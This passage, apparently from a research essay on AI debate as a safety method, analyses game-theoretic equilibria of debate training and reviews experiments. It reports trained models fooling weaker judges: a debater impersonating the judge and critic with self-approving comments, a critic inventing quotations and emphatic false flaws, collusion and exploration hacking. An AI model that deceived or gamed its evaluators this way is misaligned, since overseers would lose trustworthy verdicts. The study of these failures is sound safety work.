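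Fiegel and colleagues note that it is unclear how to average neural-network policies. Averaging the weights produces a different network, whose behaviour need not be the average of the originals' behaviour. One could draw a checkpoint at random for each conversation and use it until the conversation ends. This reproduces the averaged policy exactly if the checkpoint from every training step is saved, which takes a lot of storage for large models.

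### What is lost when the players are separated

In the game of tricks and shortcuts, suppose that honesty's payoff is $c = 0.38$ and that training produces the six dishonest pairs equally often. When the debater and judge come from the same training step, each earns 1/2 on average. If the developer draws their checkpoints independently, each averages only 1/3, the same as in random play. Either would then get 0.38 by switching to honesty, so the deployed pair is not in equilibrium.

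However, the debater still uses a trick in every debate. Separating it from the judge removes the advantage of lying, but the debater will keep lying just as often unless further training corrects it. Its reward also no longer has a lower bound. Against a judge that verifies everything, the averaged debater gets a reward of 0, although honest argument would have secured 0.38.

In the earlier simulation of fictitious play on the same game, the result depends heavily on when training stops. Stopping at round 200 leaves a judge that catches the debater's trick every time, while stopping at round 300 leaves a debater that fools the judge every time. Deploying the players' average strategies is no safer. Late in a long run, when the judge is about to change shortcuts, the debater has earned an average of about 0.59 per round and the judge 0.41. If each player's strategy were drawn independently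 from its own history, the debater would earn only 0.38 and the judge 0.35, while the debater's best reply to the judge's average strategy would still earn 0.59.

Kenton and colleagues intend to deploy only Alice, keeping her first response and discarding Bob and any later turns. Alice writes that response before Bob says anything, so removing him doesn't change her rate of dishonesty on the same questions at a given checkpoint. They also suggest sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. In that case it matters whether Alice, Bob and the judge come from the same training step, because results from training may not hold if they come from different steps.

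### Low regret over all possible texts

All of this assumes low regret. Language models write in tokens, which are word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $N = 50{,}000^{150}$ possible replies of 150 tokens, so $\ln N \approx 1{,}620$. The average regret of multiplicative weights over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, a sharper bound than the one proved earlier. Getting this bound down to 0.05 takes about 325,000 rounds on a single question, even if the debater learns after each round what every alternative reply would have earned.

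The square root comes from allowing for the worst possible opponents. If all players use suitable algorithms, regret can grow much more slowly, and *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) is part of work that aims to stop total regret from growing at all. With average regret of order $\ln N/T$, the 325,000 rounds would fall to roughly 32,000, ignoring constants. But these methods also assume that players see the rewards that the alternatives would have brought. A learner that sees only its own reward, and can't generalise from one text to another, needs a number of rounds proportional to $N$, which has 705 digits. Real models do generalise, but the regret bounds don't describe how well.

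Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume an oracle that returns a best reply to the opponent's past play with random noise added. The noise is essential because an exact best reply can switch after a tiny change in the opponent's history, and an opponent can exploit this. Without further structure in the game, an efficient algorithm whose oracle gives exact best replies still has regret of order $\sqrt N$.

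The noisy oracle adds a random bonus to each text's past score and returns the text with the highest total. Small changes in the history then rarely change which text it returns, and one call per round is enough for total regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Kalai and Vempala introduced this algorithm, called follow-the-perturbed-leader.

Chen and colleagues extend the method to internal regret, which compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by replacing one particular strategy with another. Total regret is again of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, but each round now needs about $T\ln(T/\delta)$ oracle calls, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. At 325,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, that is over five million calls per round, and each call searches all possible texts. Hazan (2023), one of the paper's coauthors, called the algorithm not yet practical in the talk *AI Safety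 by Debate via Regret Minimization*.

Their experiment tests the value of noise in prompted debates, without any training. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading test with long passages that only the debaters could see. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the debaters saw the probabilities the judge gave their answers.

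In the control condition, the models always chose their most likely next token. In the other three conditions, Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities the debaters saw, had the debaters sample their words at temperature 0.8, or did both. All three changes raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination had statistically significant effects, with $p = 0.045$ for more correct verdicts and $p = 0.035$ for fewer abstentions.

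This is weak evidence. The tests were one-tailed, and with three conditions compared against the control, a standard correction would require a $p$ below about 0.017. The experiment also did not measure regret, since it involved a few rounds of argument about one question rather than a long sequence of debates in which a policy improves.

### Hidden games

Low internal regret means little when there are this many strategies. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that a player can achieve it by choosing uniformly at random. Each text then has probability $1/N$, so replacing one text with another barely changes the player's expected payoff. A debater who writes gibberish this way would therefore have low internal regret, but high swap regret, because swap regret allows all the replacements at once.

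They make low swap regret feasible by assuming a hidden game. Some unknown set of $r$ strategies always earns more than everything outside it, whatever the opponent does, as coherent arguments might earn more than gibberish. Their basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with any one strategy.
2. In the early rounds, take each strategy found so far, ask the oracle for the best reply to the opponent's play weighted by how often that strategy was used, and add it to the list.
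3. Run an ordinary swap-regret algorithm on the list.

Every strategy the algorithm adds belongs to the hidden set, because a strategy outside it can't be a best reply. A combined version of the algorithm has total swap regret of order $\sqrt{T r^3 \ln r}$, which doesn't depend on $N$, and keeps low external regret even if there is no hidden game. But the $r^3$ factor makes the required number of rounds grow quickly with $r$. Ignoring constants, reaching an average swap regret of 0.05 takes about 920,000 rounds with ten good strategies and 1.8 billion with a hundred.

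This doesn't settle whether debaters will be honest. The hidden set probably includes convincing lies as well as honest arguments, because a convincing lie is also a coherent argument. If the set contained only honest strategies, always using one of them would beat every lie, and low external regret would already be enough. With lies in the set, low swap regret would remove those that have a better honest counterpart, but not the six pairs of tricks and shortcuts.

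Buzaglo and colleagues say the most important next step is testing on language models. Lechner and colleagues object that debaters must first learn how the judge decides. This objection applies to both papers, since both assume a fixed payoff table.

### What policy gradients can miss

Developers train language models with policy gradients, which sample outputs and raise the probability of those that earned more reward than expected, without an oracle that searches the unsampled outputs.

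A rare strategy gains probability very slowly under the plain policy gradient. Suppose an honest style of argument has probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more reward than the usual style. Multiplicative weights raises its log-odds by about $\eta\Delta$ per step, while the policy gradient, applied to the log-odds directly, raises them by only $\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\Delta = 0.2$ and a starting probability of one in a million, the honest style reaches 50% after about 690 steps under multiplicative weights and about 50 million under the policy gradient. For most of those 50 million steps, the debater's average regret is close to 0.2 and its reward curve looks flat.

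That calculation uses exact gradients. With sampling, a style that appears once in a million outputs has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 of them, in which case the update contains no information about it. This can happen even without exploration hacking, where the model deliberately avoids certain outputs, a concern Buhl and colleagues raise in their safety case.

The gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose a critic can look up a cited document and can quote from it, and each habit alone costs 0.05, because looking up without quoting wastes words and quoting from memory produces errors. Together they gain 0.2. If separate weights control the two habits, which occur independently with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the critic's gain is

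$$-0.05\,q_1 - 0.05\,q_2 + 0.3\,q_1 q_2.$$

Raising $q_1$ helps only if $q_2$ is above 1/6, and raising $q_2$ helps only if $q_1$ is above 1/6. A critic that starts with both below 1/6 will unlearn both behaviors and end with a regret of 0.2, although no small change to its weights would help. A learner that could mix complete strategies would improve by doing both together slightly more often.

"Local regret" is a weaker standard designed for such cases, and gradient methods can meet it. Chen and colleagues consider it less suitable for language games because texts are discrete. Kenton and colleagues claim only local protection against collusion. Their debaters start out not colluding, and the training is meant to rule out small steps towards collusion.

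### One network in both roles

The theory also assumes that each player can change its strategy without changing its opponent's. Kenton and colleagues use one network for both debaters, with different prompts, and each batch updates the shared weights for both roles. They acknowledge that the two debaters may interfere with each other's learning, but say that separate weights would double the memory required. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable.

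Suppose the network shares a habit of bluffing across both roles. Against a fixed opponent, bluffing raises Bob's reward by 0.3 and lowers Alice's by 0.1, which can happen even when their rewards are exactly opposed. If training weights the two roles equally, the updates favour bluffing by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the network learns to bluff in both. Bob then has no regret, but Alice has a regret of 0.1 however long training lasts. At a margin of $g = 0.2$, her regret adds 50 percentage points to the bound on dishonest weight.

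A large network can learn to limit its bluffing to prompts that assign it Bob's role, so interference may fade as training goes on. That would fix the regret, but the deployed model would still have learned to mislead a judge. Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie because they keep only Alice's first answer. When both roles share weights, however, discarding Bob's turns doesn't remove what the network learned from playing him, and the deployed model depends on its prompt to keep that behaviour out of its answers.

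### Regret of language-model agents

Researchers have measured the regret of language models directly, but mostly in a different kind of learning, where the weights stay fixed and the model chooses each action from a prompt that lists what happened in earlier rounds. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, found that average regret shrank over time for many sequences of losses and in many small repeated games when the models saw the payoffs of all options. They also found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed. To explain the successes, they showed that a model trained on the choices of people who respond to past payoffs with some noise can behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader.

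Park and colleagues also train models to minimise regret directly, which requires no examples of correct actions. They prove that, for a model with a single self-attention layer, this training can produce a known no-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the idea to swap regret and argues that off-the-shelf models still struggle with simple repeated decisions.

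These results do not show that debate training has low regret, because the learner in training is the algorithm that changes the weights. A model may make good use of past payoffs in its prompt even if its training run never tried the best strategy. The results apply more directly to deployed agents that remember earlier debates.

For such agents, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning models can do better than a CCE. If they update their beliefs about their opponents correctly and learn to play best replies, their play eventually follows a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. But a repeated game can have Nash equilibria that a single round lacks. In the debaters' prisoner's dilemma, going easy on each other in every round is a Nash equilibrium if both debaters are patient enough and each would respond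 to an attack by attacking in every later round. Exactly opposed rewards rule this out, because one debater can then gain only if the other loses.

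## What debate training experiments have shown so far

Kenton and colleagues ran the fullest test of debate training with a learned judge. Their setup is close to the case in which low regret is enough, because the judge is frozen and its verdicts give the two debaters opposite rewards. Adding a critic made the trained model somewhat more accurate and kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. The main problem was that one debater learned to exploit the judge, unlike the joint dishonesty in the two small games.

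### The game

In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, Bob reads it and writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is right. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solves about 66% of the problems itself. The debaters' model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. This imitates a future in which an older model supervises the training of a stronger one. The experiment uses the true answers only to measure accuracy, not to reward the debaters.

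The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. For each training problem, the algorithm picks a turn at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version until the judge gives a verdict. This allows it to compare several solutions to the same problem, or several critiques of the same solution.

Kenton and colleagues note that these rewards, $r$ and $1-r$, make the game constant-sum, so it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. This is true of the verdict rewards alone, but with the word-limit and format penalties the total is no longer constant. The penalties do little harm as long as honest debaters can avoid them. Kenton and colleagues don't say whether their proprietary training algorithm includes a KL penalty.

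### What the critic changed

Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob in the game, 72.6% when the judge saw only her solution, and 77.3% when her reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

The gain of two percentage points is small, and the evidence for it is somewhat weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues compared four pooled debate runs, which differed in word limit or prompt, with three runs without a critic. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison with true answers is based on a single run.

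More importantly, without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less informative, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

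The transcripts show that when Alice had no opponent, she learned to fool the judge by adding comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob that approved her own work. In one example, she got a counting problem wrong and then wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob took no part, and the judge accepted the answer. About 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

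Alice didn't develop this habit when she faced a real critic. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble about the wording of the problem. His usual prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but he received reward only for defeating Alice, and he learned to follow the reward instead of the prompt.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the data and concluded that exploiting a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. This is a problem for any guarantee based on regret, because a trick that works on nearly every problem is a good fixed strategy, and a learner with low external regret has to score about as well as that trick or better.

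### When Bob takes over

Bob's critiques needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, they grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in their own account of the work that Alice's accuracy also collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. The limit has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

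Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that withstands any critique he makes. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this because it forces Alice to be very convincing. But Bob's use of bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws gives reason to doubt the judge's verdicts.

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues similarly trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice became more accurate even though Bob misled the judge with spurious critiques. They point out that the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, had already largely mastered the problems, and believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to solve familiar problems within that limit.

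Alice can improve while the verdicts get worse because her training depends on how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one. Suppose a misleading Bob lowers the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 40%, and of wrong answers from 30% to 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still gets 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one, so Alice keeps learning. If Bob wins nearly every debate, that difference almost disappears and training barely favors right answers. This could explain why accuracy rose in one study and collapsed in the unrestricted runs of the other.

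*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge for debate training.

### Exploiting the judge is not joint dishonesty

If a judge accepts long, emphatic critiques, Bob's best reply to any solution is to write one, whether or not it is true. Dishonest play is then part of a Nash equilibrium. Low-regret learners will reach that equilibrium on average, as the theory predicts, but the assumption that every Nash equilibrium is honest fails under this judge.

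That assumption holds in joint dishonesty, where the debaters, or a debater and a trained judge, are dishonest in a way that no Nash equilibrium allows. They have no regret because their behaviour has become correlated.

| | Exploiting the judge | Joint dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Can it happen in a Nash equilibrium? | Yes | No |
| Does it need a second player that learns? | No | Yes |
| Do exactly opposed rewards and low regret prevent it? | No | Yes |
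| What would help? | A better judge, or limits on what debaters can write | More closely opposed rewards, or a stronger learning rule |

Alice's impersonations show that a model can exploit a judge without a partner. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same in a model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had held accuracy down by suppressing the model's reasoning, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was far smaller when reasoning was allowed. In one run, a panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%.

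One experiment by Kenton and colleagues starts from something like joint dishonesty. They told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong. They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. At first, Alice made obvious mistakes, and Bob often missed them or conceded. By the end, Alice had learned to ignore her prompt, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates under the weakened judge, but Bob was still convincing the judge of errors he had invented.

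This result is encouraging for Alice's honesty, but the theory also predicts it, because with opposed rewards Bob loses whenever he covers for her. A harder test would start from the same prompts but use rewards that let both debaters gain. Ignoring a prompt is also easier than unlearning a habit acquired in training, and Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild stress test.

Kenton and colleagues also tried some debates in which the judge could declare a draw. These preliminary runs did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. It's unclear whether this happened because the debaters' rewards were no longer opposed, since the paper doesn't report how draws were rewarded. If a draw counted as half a win for each debater, their rewards were still opposed.

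Debates against a frozen critic gave similarly weak results. The experimenters concluded from these runs that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside Alice. A likely explanation for the weak results is that a frozen critic and a frozen judge together form one fixed evaluator, which Alice can learn to exploit as she did the judge alone. Joint dishonesty can't explain them, since only Alice was learning.

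### Play between checkpoints

A win rate can stay steady while both debaters keep changing together. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues took checkpoints of Alice and Bob from a training run with a 100-word limit and matched each against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. Against the same opponent, later versions of Alice won more often until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did so until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress, the win rates were fairly stable, and there were no clear cycles.

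This is only weak evidence against cycles in general. In the fictitious-play cycle of tricks and shortcuts, each phase takes up about 32% of the history so far, so checkpoints 5% apart would usually fall in the same phase and behave alike. But the winner would change abruptly between phases, and the fairly stable win rates make swings that large unlikely here. Smaller cycles could still cancel out in an average over many kinds of problem. The fictitious-play cycle also requires a judge that adapts, and the judge in this experiment couldn't adapt.

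Win rates also don't measure whether the debaters are honest. Once two debaters stop improving, their win rates stay flat whether they have reached an honest equilibrium, a dishonest one, or a local optimum that small changes to the weights can't improve. The flat win rates are reassuring mainly because accuracy levelled off at about the same time and didn't fall.

Cross-play gives a lower bound on how much a player could have improved. If a later Alice beats an old Bob 3 percentage points more often than the Alice from his stage of training did, that earlier Alice could have raised her win rate against him by at least 3 points. But if no later Alice does better, a better strategy may still exist that training never found.

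### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts, without training either model. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

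Pairs benefited only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic joined in. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with a weakened judge that did little checking. Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the standard judge. With the standard judge, a reply did not help.

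Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob was unable to recognise errors. They froze Alice and trained Bob on the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge is too noisy or too hard to persuade. Either would reduce the margin $g$ by which honesty wins, and with a small margin even very low regret permits a lot of dishonesty.

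### Experiments that train more than the debaters

The danger of joint dishonesty is greater when the judge learns too, but there is little evidence about that case. Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments on code, described earlier, trained a judge together with its debaters. Among the newer experiments, the closest is in *When Debate Fails* (2026), where Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator debate about long texts. The final judge is a stronger language model that stays fixed, but Bob, the player who assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, learns to judge.

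After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained Bob to match the fixed model's labels. They updated Alice once every five batches, with a KL penalty. They rewarded Bob for accuracy rather than directly for defeating Alice, so his reward and Alice's weren't exactly opposed.

Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample transcript his probabilities were close to one half. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and her policy barely changed from the reference model. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than those with 1 billion.

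Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't translate into equilibria that gradient methods can learn, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their runs hardly support that conclusion. The main experiment had at most 100 batches, which gave Alice at most 20 rounds of updates, so the model had barely changed and hadn't converged to any equilibrium. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy labels among the likely causes.

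Other recent systems train a judge outside debate. Kim and Lee reset the weights of their judge and translators in every round so that habits don't carry over, and they train the two on separate halves of the questions. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside a model that sets tasks and one that solves them. To avoid reinforcing the judge's biases, it ranks responses by the role of the model that wrote them, not by the judge's scores. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), a single network sets the questions, answers them and judges the results, so an update for one role can change the others.

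*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which trains a model by having it disagree with itself, describes a failure closer to joint dishonesty. It says the characteristic failure of such methods is "trivial agreement", in which the opposing side concedes and the exchange stops adding anything. As one precaution, it leaves out questions that the untrained model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Bob's early concessions in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues looked similar, but training with opposed rewards eliminated them.

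### What nobody has measured

None of these debate-training studies measured regret, dishonest weight or the correlation between the players' errors. Without these measurements, an experiment can show that debate training improved a model, but not whether the training avoided a dishonest coarse correlated equilibrium.

Accuracy doesn't measure dishonest weight. At the peak of debate training, about 25% of Alice's final answers were wrong, compared with about 23% when she trained on the true answers, so most of her errors probably came from problems she couldn't solve. Dishonest weight also counts Bob's behaviour. He often made up quotations under the weakened judge, so dishonest weight may have been high in those runs even when Alice answered correctly.

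Brown, Kirch and colleagues came closest to measuring correlation. They compared how often debaters under a frozen judge agreed on different groups of questions, and ruled out collusion as the reason for slow progress on one group. Agreement alone doesn't establish collusion, though, because two honest debaters should also agree when Alice is right.

Zhou measures correlated errors more directly, but in judges instead of debaters. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. A comparable measurement for debaters would test whether Bob overlooks a particular kind of error more often during periods of training when Alice makes it.

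## How to test for dishonest equilibria and rule them out

A developer can calculate how much dishonesty is compatible with low regret among the policies a training run has produced, without measuring how the players' errors are linked. For a short list of policies, the calculation is a single linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), which standard software can solve exactly.

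### A linear program for the worst case

The developer first turns the training run into a small game:

1. For each player, list some saved checkpoints and at least one honest policy written by hand.
2. Run debates between every combination $a$ of listed strategies, and record each player's average reward $u_i(a)$, including all penalties.
3. On questions with known answers, estimate $D(a)$, the share of those debates in which some player is dishonest.
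4. Find the joint distribution $\sigma$ that solves

$$\max_{\sigma \ge 0}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,D(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \sigma(a) = 1, \qquad \sum_a \sigma(a)\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \le \varepsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

The last constraints are the CCE inequalities, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the regret the developer assumes for player $i$. If every $\varepsilon_i$ is zero, the answer is the largest dishonest weight of any exact CCE.

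The game of tricks and shortcuts has 16 outcomes and 8 CCE inequalities. At $c = 0.38$, the equal mixture of the six unequal pairs satisfies all eight inequalities, as shown earlier. All six pairs are dishonest, so the maximum probability of a dishonest outcome in a CCE is 1.

At $c = 0.55$, two of the inequalities settle the matter. A player who switches to honesty always earns $c$, so the players' combined gain from each switching alone is $2c$ minus their current total:

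| Outcome | Current total | Combined gain | At c = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick and shortcut, numbers differ | 1 | 2c − 1 | 0.10 |
| Trick and shortcut, numbers equal | 0 | 2c | 1.10 |
| Only one player honest | c | c | 0.55 |
| Both honest | 2c | 0 | 0 |

In a CCE, neither player gains on average by switching to honesty, so the sum of their gains can't be positive on average. At $c = 0.55$, that sum is positive for every dishonest outcome, so each must have probability zero.

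To test for correlated equilibria (CE) instead, the developer replaces the CCE inequalities with

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le 0 \quad\text{for every } i,\ a_i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

The three-trick game has 24 of these, and the answers are again 1 at $c = 0.38$ and 0 at $c = 0.55$. In other versions of the two small games, the CE and CCE answers differ:

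| Game | Largest dishonest weight, CCE | Largest dishonest weight, CE |
|---|---|---|
| Matching conventions, e = 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Matching conventions, e = 5 | 20% | 0% |
| Tricks and shortcuts, c = 0.38 | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but a tie pays each player 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| The same, but the debater wins ties | 93% | 0% |
| Tricks and shortcuts, c = 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

Solving the program is worth it instead of guessing, because it reaches 93%, while the construction given earlier for that version reached only 89%. The program gets the higher figure by adding rounds in which a trick meets full verification.

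The solution is also short enough to inspect. Barman and Ligett (2015) point out in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that some optimal CCE always uses few outcomes, because the best value occurs at a corner of the feasible set. In the three-trick game, nine outcomes are always enough, so a developer can read transcripts from those few pairings and see which habits would have to occur together.

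### What the test misses

The biggest gap is strategies missing from the list. If the developer lists all three tricks but every saved judge verifies everything, tricks earn nothing, and at $c = 0.38$ the program returns 0. Adding the three shortcuts raises the answer to 1. Conversely, if the list leaves out honest argument and full verification, every outcome is dishonest and the program returns 1 even at $c = 0.55$. Each new strategy adds outcomes that a CCE could use and a deviation that could break it, so the answer for a partial list is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the full game.

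Sampling error matters most near a threshold. With 20 strategies per player, there are 400 pairings. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,000 debates per pairing, or 5.2 million in total, are enough to estimate both players' rewards in all of them to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. Each CCE inequality compares two rewards, so the developer has to loosen it by 0.04 to allow for error in both. At $c = 0.55$, the loosened program allows a dishonest weight of 80%, although the true answer is 0.

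Halving the error takes four times as many debates. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) prove in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* that the same rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for an observer who must infer the players' payoffs from how they respond to payments.

The program also finds the worst CCE, which a given algorithm may never reach, as with fictitious play at $c = 0.45$.

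A quicker check compares the run itself with honest play. With 100 saved steps, the developer plays each Alice against the Bob from the same step, an honest Alice against every Bob, and an honest Bob against every Alice. That takes 300 pairings instead of 10,000 and shows how much each debater would have gained by being honest throughout. If rewards are exactly opposed and each honest policy secures at least the game's value, the two gains can't add up to less than zero. A clearly negative sum means one of these assumptions has failed. The same comparison can also be made for a debater and a trained judge, though their rewards aren't opposed to begin with. For the six unequal pairs at $c = 0.38$, the sum is −0.24.

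### A condition that covers unlisted strategies

The calculation at $c = 0.55$ works in any game, with any number of players. Choose a fixed honest strategy $h_i$ for each player, and suppose that at every outcome $a$

$$\sum_i \big[u_i(h_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \ge g\,D(a),$$

where $g > 0$ and $D(a)$ is 1 if the outcome is dishonest and 0 otherwise. Then the dishonest weight $w$ of any approximate CCE satisfies

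$$w \le \frac{\sum_i e_i}{g},$$

where $e_i$ is player $i$'s regret.

We prove this by averaging the condition over the joint distribution $\sigma$. The right-hand side becomes $g w$. The left-hand side becomes the sum of the players' average gains from switching to $h_i$, which is at most $\sum_i e_i$ because each player's gain is at most $e_i$.

The proof doesn't need opposed rewards or a frozen judge. When two debaters have opposed rewards, their current payoffs cancel in the sum, leaving the margin by which honesty beats dishonesty, so the earlier bound is a special case. If a theorem about the protocol establishes the condition for all policies, it covers strategies that no checkpoint has used.

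In the three-trick game, $g = 2c - 1$ for any $c$ between 1/2 and 1. If $c = 0.55$ and each player's regret is 0.01, the bound is 0.02/0.10 = 20%. The bound is tight, because if the players use a mix of the six unequal pairs 20% of the time and play honestly the rest of the time, each has a regret of exactly 0.01.

The matching game never meets the condition, however large the penalty for lying. If both debaters honestly use convention B, each would lose 1 by switching to A alone, and the condition doesn't allow these switches to add up to a loss at an honest outcome. The condition therefore suits protocols in which one honest strategy works whatever the opponent does, but it fails when honest players have to coordinate.

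### Why some proofs about Nash equilibria carry over

This argument resembles the smoothness arguments that economists and computer scientists use to bound the cost of selfish behaviour. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game with total payoff $W$ $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for all outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda W(s^*) - \mu W(s).$$

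Every Nash equilibrium then has a total payoff of at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the best possible, and so does every CCE. The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once per player, to show that switching to $s_i^*$ doesn't increase that player's payoff. Since $s_i^*$ is fixed in advance, low external regret implies the same condition.

Some bounds on delay in traffic routing extend to every CCE, but others don't. If the delay on each road grows linearly with the number of drivers, selfish routing causes at most 2.5 times the minimum total delay. Roughgarden proves this with a smoothness argument, so it holds for every CCE. On networks of parallel roads where every driver has the same options, the ratio is at most 4/3 in Nash equilibria where drivers don't randomise. The proofs of that bound use more detailed facts about the equilibrium, and it fails even for Nash equilibria where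 drivers randomise.

In the three-trick game, a player who switches to honesty earns $c$ whatever the other player does, so the inequality holds with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$ when $s^*$ is the honest pair. Every CCE therefore has a total payoff of at least $2c$, which gives the upper threshold of 1/2. The proof that Nash equilibria are honest above the lower threshold of 1/3 assumes that shortcut 2 is equally common whether or not the debater plays trick 1. This is true when the players act independently, but it can fail when their play is correlated.

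Adding the players' gains with equal weights can make a bound looser than necessary. *The Limits of Smoothness*, by Nadav and Roughgarden, shows that smoothness bounds apply beyond the CCEs to a larger set that also includes distributions where one player's negative regret offsets another's positive regret. Giving each player its own weight yields sharper bounds. In the paper's example with two jobs and two machines, separate weights lower the bound on the cost ratio from about 1.77 to 1.63.

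Weights also matter when rewards are on different scales. If the developer triples the judge's rewards in the three-trick game, the judge's incentives stay the same, but the unweighted condition fails at $c = 0.55$. Weighting the judge's gains by 1/3 makes the condition hold again.

In a finite game, the most general version allows a weight $z_i(a_i') \ge 0$ for every player and every fixed deviation:

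$$\sum_i \sum_{a_i'} z_i(a_i')\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \ge D(a) \quad\text{for every } a.$$

Averaging as before bounds the dishonest weight by $\sum_i e_i \sum_{a_i'} z_i(a_i')$. By linear programming duality, such weights $z_i$ exist whenever every CCE is honest, so if none exist, some CCE is dishonest. When they do exist, solving the linear program finds them. Nadav and Roughgarden call them a dual certificate.

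### Remedies tested on the two games

| Remedy | Matching conventions, e = 0.2 | Tricks and shortcuts, c = 0.38 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed rewards | Works | Works | Removes useful shared incentives |
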